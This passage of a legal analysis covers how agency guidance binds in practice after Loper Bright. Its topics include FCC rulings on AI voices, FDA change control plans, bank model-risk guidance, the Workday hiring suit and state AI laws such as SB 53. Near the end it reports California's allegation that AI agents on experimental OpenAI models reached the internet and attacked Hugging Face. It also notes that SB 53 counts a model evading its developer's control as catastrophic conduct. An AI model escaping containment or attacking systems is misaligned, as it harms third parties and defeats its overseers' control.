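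The Supreme Court could still change how much courts may defer to agencies. Law360's *Could A Criminal Sentencing Case Upend Loper Bright?* reports that Justice Neil Gorsuch fears a ruling telling trial courts to defer to the US Sentencing Commission could blow a "pretty big hole" in the Court's rejection of deference. The other justices seem less worried.

### Old definitions and new technology

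The clearest technology case is about net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should not selectively block or slow traffic. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) can impose strict rules on a "telecommunications service", such as a telephone line, but not on an "information service". Congress wrote both definitions in 1996. The FCC put broadband in the stricter category in 2015, removed it under the first Trump administration, and put it back in 2024. A federal appeals court upheld the first two decisions under Chevron.

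In January 2025 the Sixth Circuit Court of Appeals struck down the FCC's 2024 order. It reasoned that broadband providers offer customers at least the ability to retrieve information, which fits the statute's definition of an information service. Under Chevron, a later FCC could have changed the classification again, but now it would have to persuade Congress or the Supreme Court to do so.

Bressman and Stack (2025), in *Regulatory Settlement, Stare Decisis, and Loper Bright*, traced rules that the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld under Chevron's second step between 2004 and 2024, and found that agencies rarely reversed them. They conclude that net neutrality, which opponents of Chevron often cited as proof that agencies kept reversing themselves, is unrepresentative.

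The FDA lost a similar case over medical tests that a single laboratory designs and uses itself. In 2024 it issued a rule treating them as "devices", a term its statute defines broadly. According to *Healthcare Law in the First Year After Loper Bright*, the agency drafted the rule to stress the best reading of the statute rather than its own expertise. A federal judge still struck the rule down in 2025, holding that the plain text required the opposite result, and the government did not appeal.

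### AI voices in robocalls

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 restricts calls that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice" without the recipient's consent. People who receive illegal calls can sue for $500 a call, or up to $1,500 if the caller broke the law knowingly. In February 2024, weeks after New Hampshire voters received calls imitating President Biden's voice, the FCC ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial".

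At the time, many trial judges would have considered themselves bound by that ruling. The Hobbs Act gives appeals courts exclusive power to decide whether FCC orders are valid, and parties have 60 days to challenge one. Several courts took this to mean that a judge in a private lawsuit had to follow the FCC's reading.

In June 2025, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that a trial judge should have interpreted a statute independently, with appropriate respect for the FCC's view, instead of following the agency's ruling. In that case, *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson Corp.*, a chiropractic practice had sued McKesson, a healthcare company, over unwanted faxes. During the suit, the FCC ruled that the statute did not cover faxes received through an online service, and the judge followed that ruling.

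A company sued privately over AI calls can argue that the FCC misread "artificial" in its 2024 ruling, even if the company never challenged that ruling. In such a suit, the ruling carries about as much weight as nonbinding guidance.

The FCC's reading is probably right. "Artificial" must cover something that "prerecorded" does not, and a synthetic voice is the obvious candidate. Speech synthesisers existed in 1991, so the FCC doesn't need a new meaning for the word. A defendant could reply that Congress meant machines that talk without listening, and that an AI agent holding a conversation is closer to a human caller.

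No appeals court appears to have settled whether a voice that AI generates during a call is "artificial". The question matters most for conversations in which AI generates the voice live, because the words "prerecorded voice" already cover recordings, such as those played in the New Hampshire calls. The FCC's $6 million fine against Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind those calls, was for faking caller ID rather than for using an AI voice.

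Trial courts may well disagree about an agency's reading. Craig records that several in 2024 accepted the FCC's view that mobile-phone users can count as "residential" subscribers. In July 2025, a month after *McLaughlin*, a federal court in Illinois rejected the FCC's position that text messages count as calls under the do-not-call provisions, while one in Oregon accepted it.

### Copyright in AI output

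The US Copyright Office won its main AI case without needing deference. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, applied to register an image and named a machine as its only author. The office refused because the work had no human author. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., agreed, relying on the text of the Copyright Act of 1976. The Act bases the length of copyright on the author's life, lets an author's surviving spouse and children inherit certain rights, and requires a signature to transfer ownership, none of which makes sense if the author is a machine. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026.

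The office also had history on its side, having required a human author since before the 1976 Act.

The ruling doesn't settle the harder questions in the office's AI guidance. In 2023 the office told applicants to disclose AI-generated material in their works and to claim only the human contribution. In January 2025 it added that prompts alone generally do not give a user enough control to be the author of the result. Thaler had named the machine as sole author, so the court did not have to decide how much human input is enough. Jason Allen, who says he used at least 624 prompts to make a prize-winning image, sued the office in 2024 over that question. The Act does not define "author", so its text will help the office less in his case than it did against Thaler.

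## When does guidance bind in practice, and when do courts strike it down for that?

Companies that need a permit and banks that face repeated examinations have good reason to follow guidance they could lawfully ignore, because a delayed product or a poor rating is usually worse for them than doing what the guidance recommends. Agencies can lawfully benefit from this pressure, but if they treat the guidance as binding, a court can strike it down as a rule issued without the required notice and comment.

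### How FDA advice becomes a duty

Medical-device law is poorly suited to AI software because developers keep changing the software. Many devices need FDA authorisation before sale, and a later change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness generally needs a new submission. A company that retrains its model every few months could spend much of its time waiting for the FDA to decide.

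In December 2022 Congress created the predetermined change control plan as a way around this. Under the U.S. Code section on these plans, a company needs no new submission for a change that is consistent with a plan the FDA has already approved or cleared. The section requires only that a plan describe the planned changes, though the FDA may also demand that it include certain labelling, notifications and performance requirements.

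Most of the detail comes from FDA guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which the agency reissued in August 2025. It recommends a plan with three parts: a description of each change; a protocol for making and testing it, with pass marks set in advance; and an assessment of the benefits and risks. Every page is headed "Contains Nonbinding Recommendations", and a company may propose another approach that satisfies the statute.

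Suppose Alder, the developer from the earlier examples, wants to sell a version of its model that flags suspicious skin lesions, and to retrain it as new images come in. The advice then turns into a duty in four steps:

1. Alder writes its plan in the three recommended parts. It could do something else, but it would have to persuade a reviewer. Federal law tells FDA staff not to depart from the agency's guidance without good reason and a supervisor's agreement.
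2. Alder submits the plan with its application for the device, and the FDA reviews the two together.
3. If the FDA authorises the device, the plan becomes part of the device's official description. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) warns that the company must then carry out updates exactly as the plan specifies.
4. If Alder releases an update without running a test that the plan promised, the plan no longer covers that update. According to the FDA, such a deviation would generally make the device "adulterated and misbranded", and the agency can go to court to seize it or stop its sale.

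Alder is bound by a plan it wrote itself, following guidance it was free to reject. The plan binds Alder because the statute exempts only changes that are consistent with it. The guidance can therefore include stern warnings about deviations without amounting to a binding rule.

One company's change control plan can also affect its competitors. When the FDA authorises a new type of device unlike any on the market, it sets "special controls" that later makers of that type must meet. The FDA expects these controls to include requirements for change control plans in some cases.

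Even FDA officials can make it unclear whether guidance is advice or a requirement. According to MedTech Dive's paraphrase, Michelle Tarver, who heads the agency's device centre, told a conference that developers are required to train AI algorithms on data that reflects the intended patients. The FDA's guidance on change control plans says only that training data "typically should be representative" of those patients. Tarver may have meant that a company could not otherwise prove its device safe and effective, as the statute requires. Either way, a company about to apply to the FDA has little reason to treat the advice as optional.

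### Bank examiners and model risk

Bank regulators rely more on repeated inspections than on a single application. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued guidance on "model risk", usually called SR 11-7. Model risk is the danger of losing money or making bad decisions by relying on a model, such as one that predicts which borrowers will default. In SR 11-7, the agencies told banks to keep an inventory of their models, have people independent of the developers challenge them, and review each one at least once a year.

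SR 11-7 contained no penalties. But an examiner who found that a bank had never validated its loan model could record this as a "matter requiring attention", which the bank's board had to answer. If the bank did not fix the problem, the examiner could lower its confidential rating, and a low rating can delay a merger. The bank could dispute the finding, but it would face the same people at the next examination. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) notes that banks and their service providers relied heavily on the guidance.

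In 2021 the bank agencies adopted regulations under which examiners would not criticise a bank merely for departing from guidance. In April 2026 they replaced SR 11-7 itself, together with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, a third bank regulator that had adopted it in 2017. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) says that it sets no enforceable standards and that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It drops the annual review, lets the frequency of validation vary with the model, and excludes simple spreadsheets and rule-based software.

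A footnote limits the promise by preserving examiners' power to act against violations of law, or against "unsafe or unsound practices", that result from poor management of model risk. Congress gave the agencies power to order banks to stop such practices, so the threat of enforcement always came from the statute. An examiner can no longer object just because a bank skipped a validation report, but can object if the unvalidated model is leading it to make bad loans. The 2026 text still recommends inventories, validation and independent challenge, so a careful bank will probably keep most of what it built under SR 11-7.

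The new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI models because the agencies consider them "novel and rapidly evolving". A bank that uses Alder's model to help decide on loans must still avoid unsafe practices, but has no official description of how to do so with this kind of model. For generative AI, banks have lost some of the predictability that made them willing to follow guidance. In April 2026 the agencies planned to ask the public for information about such models, according to KPMG (2026).

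### When a court treats guidance as a rule

A company that challenges guidance in court must usually show two things. The first is that the document is a "final agency action", because the APA generally allows suits only against those. The second is that the agency broke the law by issuing it, most often because the document is really a legislative rule and needed notice and comment.

*Bennett v. Spear* (1997) supplies the test for finality. An action is final if it completes the agency's decision-making and either determines rights or obligations or has legal consequences. A draft is normally not final because the agency is still deciding, and advice is normally not final if it has no legal effect. In *Bennett*, the Fish and Wildlife Service had advised that a federal irrigation project in Oregon and California threatened two species of fish, and that the government should keep reservoirs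 above certain levels. Ranchers and irrigation districts who wanted the water sued. The agency running the project was technically free to ignore the advice, but it risked penalties if it did so and harmed the fish. The Supreme Court held that the advice was final.

To decide whether a final document is a legislative rule, courts apply slightly different tests to the two main kinds of guidance. For an interpretive rule, they ask whether the duty comes from existing law or from the document itself. In *American Mining Congress v. Mine Safety and Health Administration* (1993), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., asked, among other things, whether the agency would have an adequate legal basis for enforcement without the document. If not, the document creates law rather than explaining it. For a policy statement, courts ask whether the agency and its staff remain free to decide otherwise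 in a particular case.

The FDA lost on the second question in *Community Nutrition Institute v. Young* (1987). It had set "action levels" for contaminants in food, including a poison that mould produces in corn, and said they were only a guide to its enforcement. The same appeals court noted that the FDA wrote as if food above the level was unlawful and expected producers to obtain exceptions. The court held that the levels therefore bound the agency and needed notice and comment.

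*Appalachian Power v. EPA* (2000) is the best-known example of a court finding guidance binding despite its label. The EPA had issued guidance telling state officials when to add monitoring requirements to air-pollution permits. The EPA stated in the last paragraph that the document was solely guidance and not final action. The court called this paragraph boilerplate and wrote of the rest, "It commands, it requires, it orders, it dictates." The court explained that a document is binding in practice if the agency treats it as controlling in the field, bases enforcement on it, or leads companies and state officials to believe that the agency will declare permits invalid unless they comply with it. The court set aside the whole guidance.

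That reasoning seems to cover a great deal of guidance, but the same court later read it more narrowly. In *National Mining Association v. McCarthy* (2014), mining companies and states challenged EPA guidance that recommended limits on salts in streams near Appalachian coal mines. The court accepted that companies might conform because "the writing is on the wall" about what they would need for a permit. But it gave most weight to a document's actual legal effect, and it refused to review the guidance because permit applicants could legally ignore it. Economic pressure alone may not be enough. A company has a much stronger case if it can show that officials refuse to consider any alternative.

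In *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers*, the Supreme Court declined to consider whether the Labor Department's document was more than an interpretive rule, because the trade association had treated it as one throughout the case. The Court therefore did not draw the line between explaining law and making it, and the freedom it gave agencies covers only documents that really are interpretations.

### One guidance document, worded twice

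Suppose an agency licenses medical software under a statute that requires applicants to show that their products are "reasonably safe". Its regulations list what an application must contain, and outside testing is not on the list. The agency then decides to publish guidance on language models. It could write, "Applicants should consider having independent experts test the model. We will also consider other evidence of safety." Or it could write, "Applicants must submit an independent test. Staff will return applications without one."

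| Question | "Should consider" | "Must submit" | "Should consider", but staff return every application without a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the agency finished deciding? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does the document have legal consequences? | No | Yes, Alder cannot get its application reviewed | Yes, if Alder can prove the practice |
| Can staff accept other evidence? | Yes | No | Only on paper |
| Likely result in court | The court dismisses the suit | The court sets the guidance aside | Probably set aside, as in *Appalachian Power* |

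If the statute already required an independent test, the second version would only repeat that requirement and would be an interpretive rule, even with the word "must." Here, the new duty appears only in the guidance, and the agency skipped notice and comment.

The last column describes the most realistic case, which is also the hardest to prove. Alder would need to show a pattern in how staff handle applications, many of which are confidential. It would also be suing the office that decides whether it can sell its product. A trade association can sue without exposing any one applicant, which may be why associations often appear in these cases.

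Winning may not get Alder a licence either. The agency can still decide that Alder's product is not reasonably safe without an independent test, but it has to explain why that is so for this product and respond to Alder's other evidence.

### The executive branch's own limits

Agencies also restrict their own use of guidance, through rules like the bank regulators' and through internal instructions. On 5 February 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi sent Department of Justice employees a memorandum titled *Reinstating the Prohibition on Improper Guidance Documents*. She wrote that guidance is unlawful if it skips the required rulemaking process but purports to directly affect private parties' rights and obligations. She also rescinded a more permissive memorandum from 2021 and ordered a report on how to eliminate improper uses of guidance.

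Bondi's memorandum matters beyond the department's own guidance because Justice Department lawyers bring many cases for other agencies. In a 2018 memorandum, Rachel Brand, a senior official, told them not to use their enforcement powers to turn guidance into binding rules. Burba and Mathur (2025), in *DOJ’s Shifting View of Guidance Documents*, write that Bondi revived the substance of that instruction. This is a reasonable reading of her memorandum's title, but its text does not mention Brand's memorandum or say how lawyers should use other agencies' guidance in a lawsuit. A law firm writing on Mondaq also expects less reliance on guidance in fraud cases. Brand's memorandum still let lawyers use guidance to help show that a company knew what the law required, and Bondi's does not clearly forbid this.

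The memorandum has the same weakness as the documents it criticises, because a footnote says that it creates no right enforceable against the government. If a department lawyer relied too heavily on AI guidance, the defendant could complain to a supervisor, but would have to base any argument in court on the APA or the underlying statute. A later Attorney General can also withdraw the memorandum, as Bondi did with its predecessor.

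President Trump's Executive Order 14192, from January 2025, also tells agencies to identify ten existing rules for repeal for each new one, and it counts guidance documents as rules. That removes some of the speed advantage that made guidance attractive.

### Withdrawn guidance and the Workday case

In May 2023 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal laws against job discrimination, published a document explaining how those laws apply to hiring software. It took the document off its website on 27 January 2025, a week after President Trump took office. In May 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) withdrew two circulars, from 2022 and 2023, which had told lenders they must give specific reasons for refusing credit even if a complex algorithm made the decision.

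Neither withdrawal changed the underlying statute. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act still entitles a rejected borrower to specific reasons. Title VII, the main federal law on job discrimination, still forbids hiring practices with an unjustified "disparate impact", which look neutral but exclude disproportionately many people of, for example, one race or sex. The EEOC could not have made its guidance more durable by issuing it as a binding rule, because Congress never gave it power to make substantive rules under Title VII. In *Texas v. EEOC* (2019), the Fifth Circuit relied on that lack of power when it barred the commission from treating an earlier guidance document, on applicants' criminal records, as binding.

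*Mobley v. Workday* shows that a lawsuit can continue after an agency deletes the guidance cited to support it. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs through Workday's recruitment software and got none of them. In 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers. The EEOC backed him, citing guidance it later deleted.

Mobley's main difficulty was that Workday had not been the employer. But Title VII also covers an employer's "agent". In July 2024 Rita Lin, a federal trial judge in California, allowed the disparate-impact claims to proceed on the theory that employers had delegated part of their hiring to Workday. Lin reasoned that the software, as Mobley described it, was "participating in the decisionmaking process" rather than mechanically applying the employers' criteria. In *Algorithm as Agent*, an essay in the *Stanford Law Review*,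 Chang points out that this theory never relied on the EEOC. Congress left "agent" undefined, so courts give the word its ordinary legal meaning. Chang argues that Loper Bright helps Mobley here because it requires courts to adopt the best reading of the statute.

In May 2025, four months after the EEOC removed its guidance, Lin let Mobley notify other applicants aged 40 or over that they could join his age claim. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) stressed that the bar for this step was low.

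In January 2026, Workday tried to use Loper Bright against the age claim, arguing that the Age Discrimination in Employment Act lets employees, but not job applicants, sue over disparate impact. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere had agreed. A 2017 decision from Lin's own court had gone the other way, but Workday said that decision rested on deference to the EEOC. Lin rejected the argument in March 2026, finding that the 2017 decision had not depended on deference (HR Dive, 2026). Lin added that the EEOC's longstanding view that the Act protects applicants was persuasive under Skidmore. That view is older than the deleted AI guidance and separate from it, so it still helped the plaintiffs after the deletion.

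Lin has since let claims under California law proceed because Workday allegedly designs and runs its screening tools from the state, according to *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood). *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Lin also refused to let Workday appeal immediately on the age claim. An appeals court could still side with Workday later.

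No court has yet found that Workday's software discriminated. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked Lin to break up the group of more than 15,000 people who had joined the age claim, and to refuse to certify wider classes for race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports Workday's argument that there is no evidence its AI features scored or screened most of them. Workday also says the plaintiffs report similar results from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

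The loss of the guidance still matters because employers no longer have the EEOC's explanation of how to check a hiring tool for bias, and applicants have lost a public enforcer. In an April 2025 order that Chang also discusses, the President told agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. Private plaintiffs can take over some of this enforcement, but they need lawyers willing to spend years on a case and records held by the vendor and its customers.

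### Why frontier developers feel this pressure least

Companies follow guidance from the FDA and bank regulators because they need permission or face inspection. A frontier developer needs no federal licence to train or release a general-purpose model, and no federal examiner asks for its validation reports each year. Early government access to models under Executive Order 14409 is voluntary, so an agency cannot delay a release because a developer declines. If Alder ignores advice on testing its general model, officials have no pending application to hold up.

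Some pressure reaches developers through their customers. Suppose a device maker builds its lesion detector on Alder's model, and Alder replaces that model with a new version. The device maker may be unable to release the update under its change control plan, so it will want Alder to keep the old version available or share test results. Banks may make similar requests, since the Federal Reserve recommends that banks validate models they buy, even when the vendor keeps the code and data secret. But that guidance excludes generative AI, and a large developer can refuse a small customer's terms. Because the pressure concerns particular uses, such as diagnosing a disease, it also gives Alder much less reason to test whether its general model could help someone carry out a cyberattack.

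## How do state laws turn voluntary frameworks into duties and defences?

A state legislature can impose on frontier developers the kind of duty that federal guidance cannot, and Loper Bright does not prevent this. In that case, the Supreme Court interpreted the APA, which covers only federal agencies. The decision does not limit what a state may enact or govern how far state courts defer to state agencies that apply state law. If a state statute requires companies to follow a NIST document, the duty comes from the state, so it does not matter whether NIST had the power to bind them. The federal Constitution or a federal statute can still override state laws, and the Trump administration is trying to displace many state AI laws.

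### What each law does with outside standards

*Incentives or Obligations?*, written by Fryc for the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, compares how five states have used voluntary AI standards. Some laws mandate a framework or make following one an affirmative defence. Others require companies to publish how they use outside standards, if they use any. Under several bills, a court would presume that a company following the framework had obeyed the law, and the other side would usually have to prove otherwise.

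| Law | Role of outside standards | In force from | Enforcer | Maximum civil penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado SB 24-205 (2024) | Mandate, plus an affirmative defence | Never | – | – |
| Colorado SB 26-189 (2026) | Probably none | 1 January 2027 | Attorney general | $20,000 per violation |
| Montana SB 212 (2025) | Mandate to consider them, for critical infrastructure | 2025 | Apparently none named | Apparently none |
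| Texas HB 149 (2025) | Part of a defence | 1 January 2026 | Attorney general | $200,000 per violation, or $40,000 a day if it continues |
| California SB 53 (2025) | Disclosure, plus a duty to follow the company's own framework | 1 January 2026 | Attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act (2025) | Disclosure | 1 January 2027 | Attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

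### The mandate that Colorado repealed

Colorado's 2024 act covered "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. A company using such a system (a "deployer") had to run a risk management programme in line with the NIST AI RMF, ISO 42001 (an international standard for managing AI) or another "nationally or internationally recognized" framework. Following one of these frameworks also gave deployers and developers an affirmative defence if the attorney general accused them of breaking the act. A deployer could therefore use the same framework for its required programme and as a defence to claims under other parts of the act.

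No company ever had to comply with the Colorado AI Act. A federal court blocked its enforcement on 27 April 2026 (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May, weeks before the act was due to take effect on 30 June. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the change to growing concern about overregulation.

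The replacement, SB 26-189, regulates automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions about consumers. It requires companies to make disclosures and keep records, but drops the duty of reasonable care and the annual impact assessments, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. A state working group had already removed the references to outside standards from its draft, as Fryc notes, so the NIST AI RMF probably has no formal role in the new law. The attorney general must issue rules on the disclosures by 1 January 2027, when the law takes effect. A court challenge by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, could delay that date, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

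Montana's much narrower mandate requires deployers of AI in critical infrastructure to have a risk management framework that considers outside standards. The duty to consider them is weak, because a power company could arguably comply by studying the NIST AI RMF and recording its reasons for rejecting most of it. The act also appears to set no penalty.

### The Texas defence is narrower than it looks

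Summaries of the Texas law, including Fryc's, tend to describe a defence for any company that complies with the NIST AI RMF. The text of the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149* gives companies less than that. A defendant escapes liability if it "discovers a violation" in one of four ways:

- through feedback from a developer, a deployer or anyone else who believes a violation has occurred;
- through testing, including attempts to make the system misbehave;
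- by following guidelines set by state agencies;
- through an internal review, if it "substantially complies" with the latest version of NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework.

The framework matters only for the last of these. The law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon, in *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill*, also reads the provision as covering violations that a company discovers itself. A company that follows NIST's advice perfectly but learns of its violation from the attorney general's lawsuit would struggle to use the defence. The defence doesn't expressly require the company to fix what it found, though a judge may be reluctant to excuse a company that continued the violation.

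The Generative AI Profile, a companion to the AI RMF, applies it to systems that produce text, images and similar content. The AI RMF presumably qualifies as another recognised framework. Because the Texas act refers to the "most recent version" of the profile, a revision by NIST could change what a Texas company has to prove without a vote by the Texas legislature.

Companies may seldom need the defence, because the act mostly prohibits intentional wrongdoing. For example, a company may not deploy AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and a disparate impact alone does not prove that intent. The act also presumes that a defendant used reasonable care, whether or not it followed a framework. Before suing, the attorney general must give the company notice and 60 days to cure the violation. Nobody else can sue under the act, although state licensing agencies can add penalties of up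 to $100,000 after a court finds a violation and the attorney general recommends further action.

### How SB 53 makes a company's own framework binding

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is aimed at the most capable models. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. The heaviest duties apply to developers of these models whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

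These large developers must write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework" for managing catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve certain conduct by the model, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

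The framework has to cover ten topics, including how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, uses outside testers and protects unreleased models from theft. Another topic is how the company incorporates national and international standards and industry best practices. SB 53 doesn't name NIST or require any particular standard, and a company could apparently satisfy this requirement by explaining that it uses none.

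The penalty section makes the framework enforceable. A large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" owes up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, and must prove that the company departed from its framework, but not that the departure endangered anyone. Liability for the departure alone makes the framework binding under the ACUS test for policy statements, even though a private company wrote it.

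Other provisions make departures from the framework easier to detect. When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish summaries of the risk assessments it carried out under its framework and their results. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, but statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. Employees who work on the risk of serious incidents can report violations to the attorney general, and the developer may not retaliate against them.

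Under SB 53, a developer can still weaken its framework, as long as it publishes any material change and a justification within 30 days. The law also gives companies' lawyers a reason to draft loosely, because a promise to have outsiders test every model for two weeks is easy to break, while one to evaluate models "as appropriate" is almost impossible to break. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, has complained of "how low the floor SB 53 sets is".

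New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach, according to Fryc, and requires developers to disclose how they "handle" outside standards. The dates and penalties in the table come from Governor Kathy Hochul's office, which announced them when she signed the act in December 2025.

### When federal guidance becomes state law

SB 53 can also give federal guidance direct legal force. Ordinarily, a frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. But the office may adopt regulations that designate a federal law, regulation or "guidance document" as an alternative to these rules. The designated text must set incident-reporting standards that are substantially equivalent to California's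 or stricter, and it must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk.

A developer opts into the alternative by declaring its intent to the office. After that, meeting the federal standards counts as compliance with California's reporting rules, and failing to meet those standards "shall constitute a violation of this chapter".

Suppose the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests frontier models by agreement with developers, publishes guidance asking companies to report such incidents to it within ten days. The California office designates the guidance, and Alder, the developer from the earlier examples, declares that it will meet the state's reporting requirement by following it. If Alder then reports an incident on the twelfth day, it violates state law, even though the guidance is not binding under federal law and California's ordinary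 deadline is still three days away.

It is less clear which breaches would cost Alder money, because the penalty section lists particular failures instead of covering every violation. A late report probably counts as failing "to report an incident as required", but ignoring some other recommendation in the guidance might not. Alder could also revoke its declaration and return to California's own rules. The clause covers only incident reporting, so California could not use it to make the whole NIST AI RMF binding.

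### The accusations against OpenAI

The Midas Project made the first public accusation of a violation in February 2026, about six weeks after SB 53 took effect. It argued that OpenAI had broken its own safety commitments, and therefore the law, by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied (Nolan, 2026). The attorney general's office told Fortune (2026) only that it was "committed to enforcing the laws of our state".

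A second set of accusations, in September, is easier to check. In May, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework, which said it would assess each new model for four kinds of risk and assign a tier from one to three for each: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI published no tiers for the preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI did publish evaluations under its older Preparedness Framework, but the Midas Project points out that that framework doesn't include an assessment of loss of control.

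OpenAI answers that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach, and that the newer document explains how its practices fit regulatory requirements. Even if true, this doesn't explain the missing tiers. Either OpenAI never assigned them, which seems to depart from its framework, or it assigned them privately and seems to have left the results out of the reports that SB 53 requires with each release. OpenAI's best argument is probably that its evaluations under the older framework count as the promised assessments, but that is hard to defend for loss of control.

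California has since sued OpenAI, but the caption of the complaint cites older laws. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation in August and served a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Barmann's *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (2026) reports that he filed suit in San Francisco on 16 November. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* invokes the state's unfair competition law and its public nuisance statute. It alleges that in July hundreds of AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source AI, for about two and a half days. Bonta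 says OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them without proper oversight while assuring the public that it had strict control.

Bonta had practical reasons to rely on the older laws. SB 53 provides for penalties but no injunction against unsafe testing, and its cap of $1 million per violation is small for a company of OpenAI's size. Much of its definition of a critical safety incident requires physical injury or catastrophic damage, which a cyberattack on one company may not cause. A breach of SB 53 could also be an "unlawful" business practice under California's unfair competition law, so the two approaches can overlap. As of early December 2026, California does not appear to have collected any penalty under SB 53 itself, so no court has yet explained how closely a company must follow its own framework.

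### Audits without a duty to have one

On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that could make compliance easier to check. SB 813, whose text GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations" to assess the risks of AI systems. These organisations may charge the companies they assess, but the fee cannot depend on the result. AB 1405 requires a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029 and bars unregistered auditors from then on, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

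However, SB 813 expressly does not require developers to be audited. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, but legislators dropped the requirement. Illinois went further in July 2026 with an act that requires annual independent audits of major frontier developers (StateScoop, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026).

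When someone sues over harm from an AI system, SB 813 makes an audit performed under its standards "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The original bill would have helped developers more. According to the legislative history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a developer whose model had a certificate from an approved private body would have had a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, which the injured person would have had to overcome. SB 813 still gives developers some protection, since failing to meet one of its standards does not by itself make a company liable.

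The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both laws because they would create a separate Californian regime while national and international standards were still developing. SB 813 partly addresses this objection by directing the agency to align its criteria with existing standards where practicable. OpenAI supported both laws, which place little burden on it as long as audits remain optional.

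### Bills that would offer more protection

Bills in other states would give companies stronger protection than Texas or California does. Under Washington's HB 2157, a company that follows the NIST AI RMF or ISO 42001 would be presumed to comply with the statute. Illinois (SB 3502 and SB 3590), Maryland (HB 712) and Vermont (H 792) have considered "safe harbours" from product-liability suits. A developer would qualify by testing and auditing its system in line with industry best practice, and by giving the attorney general a data sheet on the system's training data, foreseeable risks and test results. A deployer would only need a risk management framework that incorporates outside standards. All these bills were pending when Fryc surveyed them.

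The Texas defence can deprive the state of a penalty, but a safe harbour from product liability could leave an injured person without compensation. In return, the public would get a data sheet and some assurance that the developer had tested its product. Whether that is a good bargain depends heavily on who decides what best practice is, which the bills mostly leave open.

### Two companies cite the same framework

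Suppose Alder is based in California and is large enough for SB 53's heaviest duties to apply. Birch, a Houston company, uses Alder's model to screen home rental applicants. Both companies state in their policies that they follow the NIST AI RMF.

A manager at Birch tells staff to configure the system to mark down applicants from certain countries. This is intentional discrimination by national origin, which the Texas act prohibits. Birch's compliance team finds the instruction during a routine internal review. If the attorney general sues, Birch can escape liability under the act by proving that it substantially complied with the framework. It will need records to prove this, such as an inventory of its AI systems and the results of its checks for bias. If it has no such records and the court finds that the violation cannot be cured, Birch faces a penalty of $80,000 to $200,000.

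Birch would not need the framework if it had found the problem through testing or an applicant's complaint. Even a successful defence would not protect it from a suit under federal housing law.

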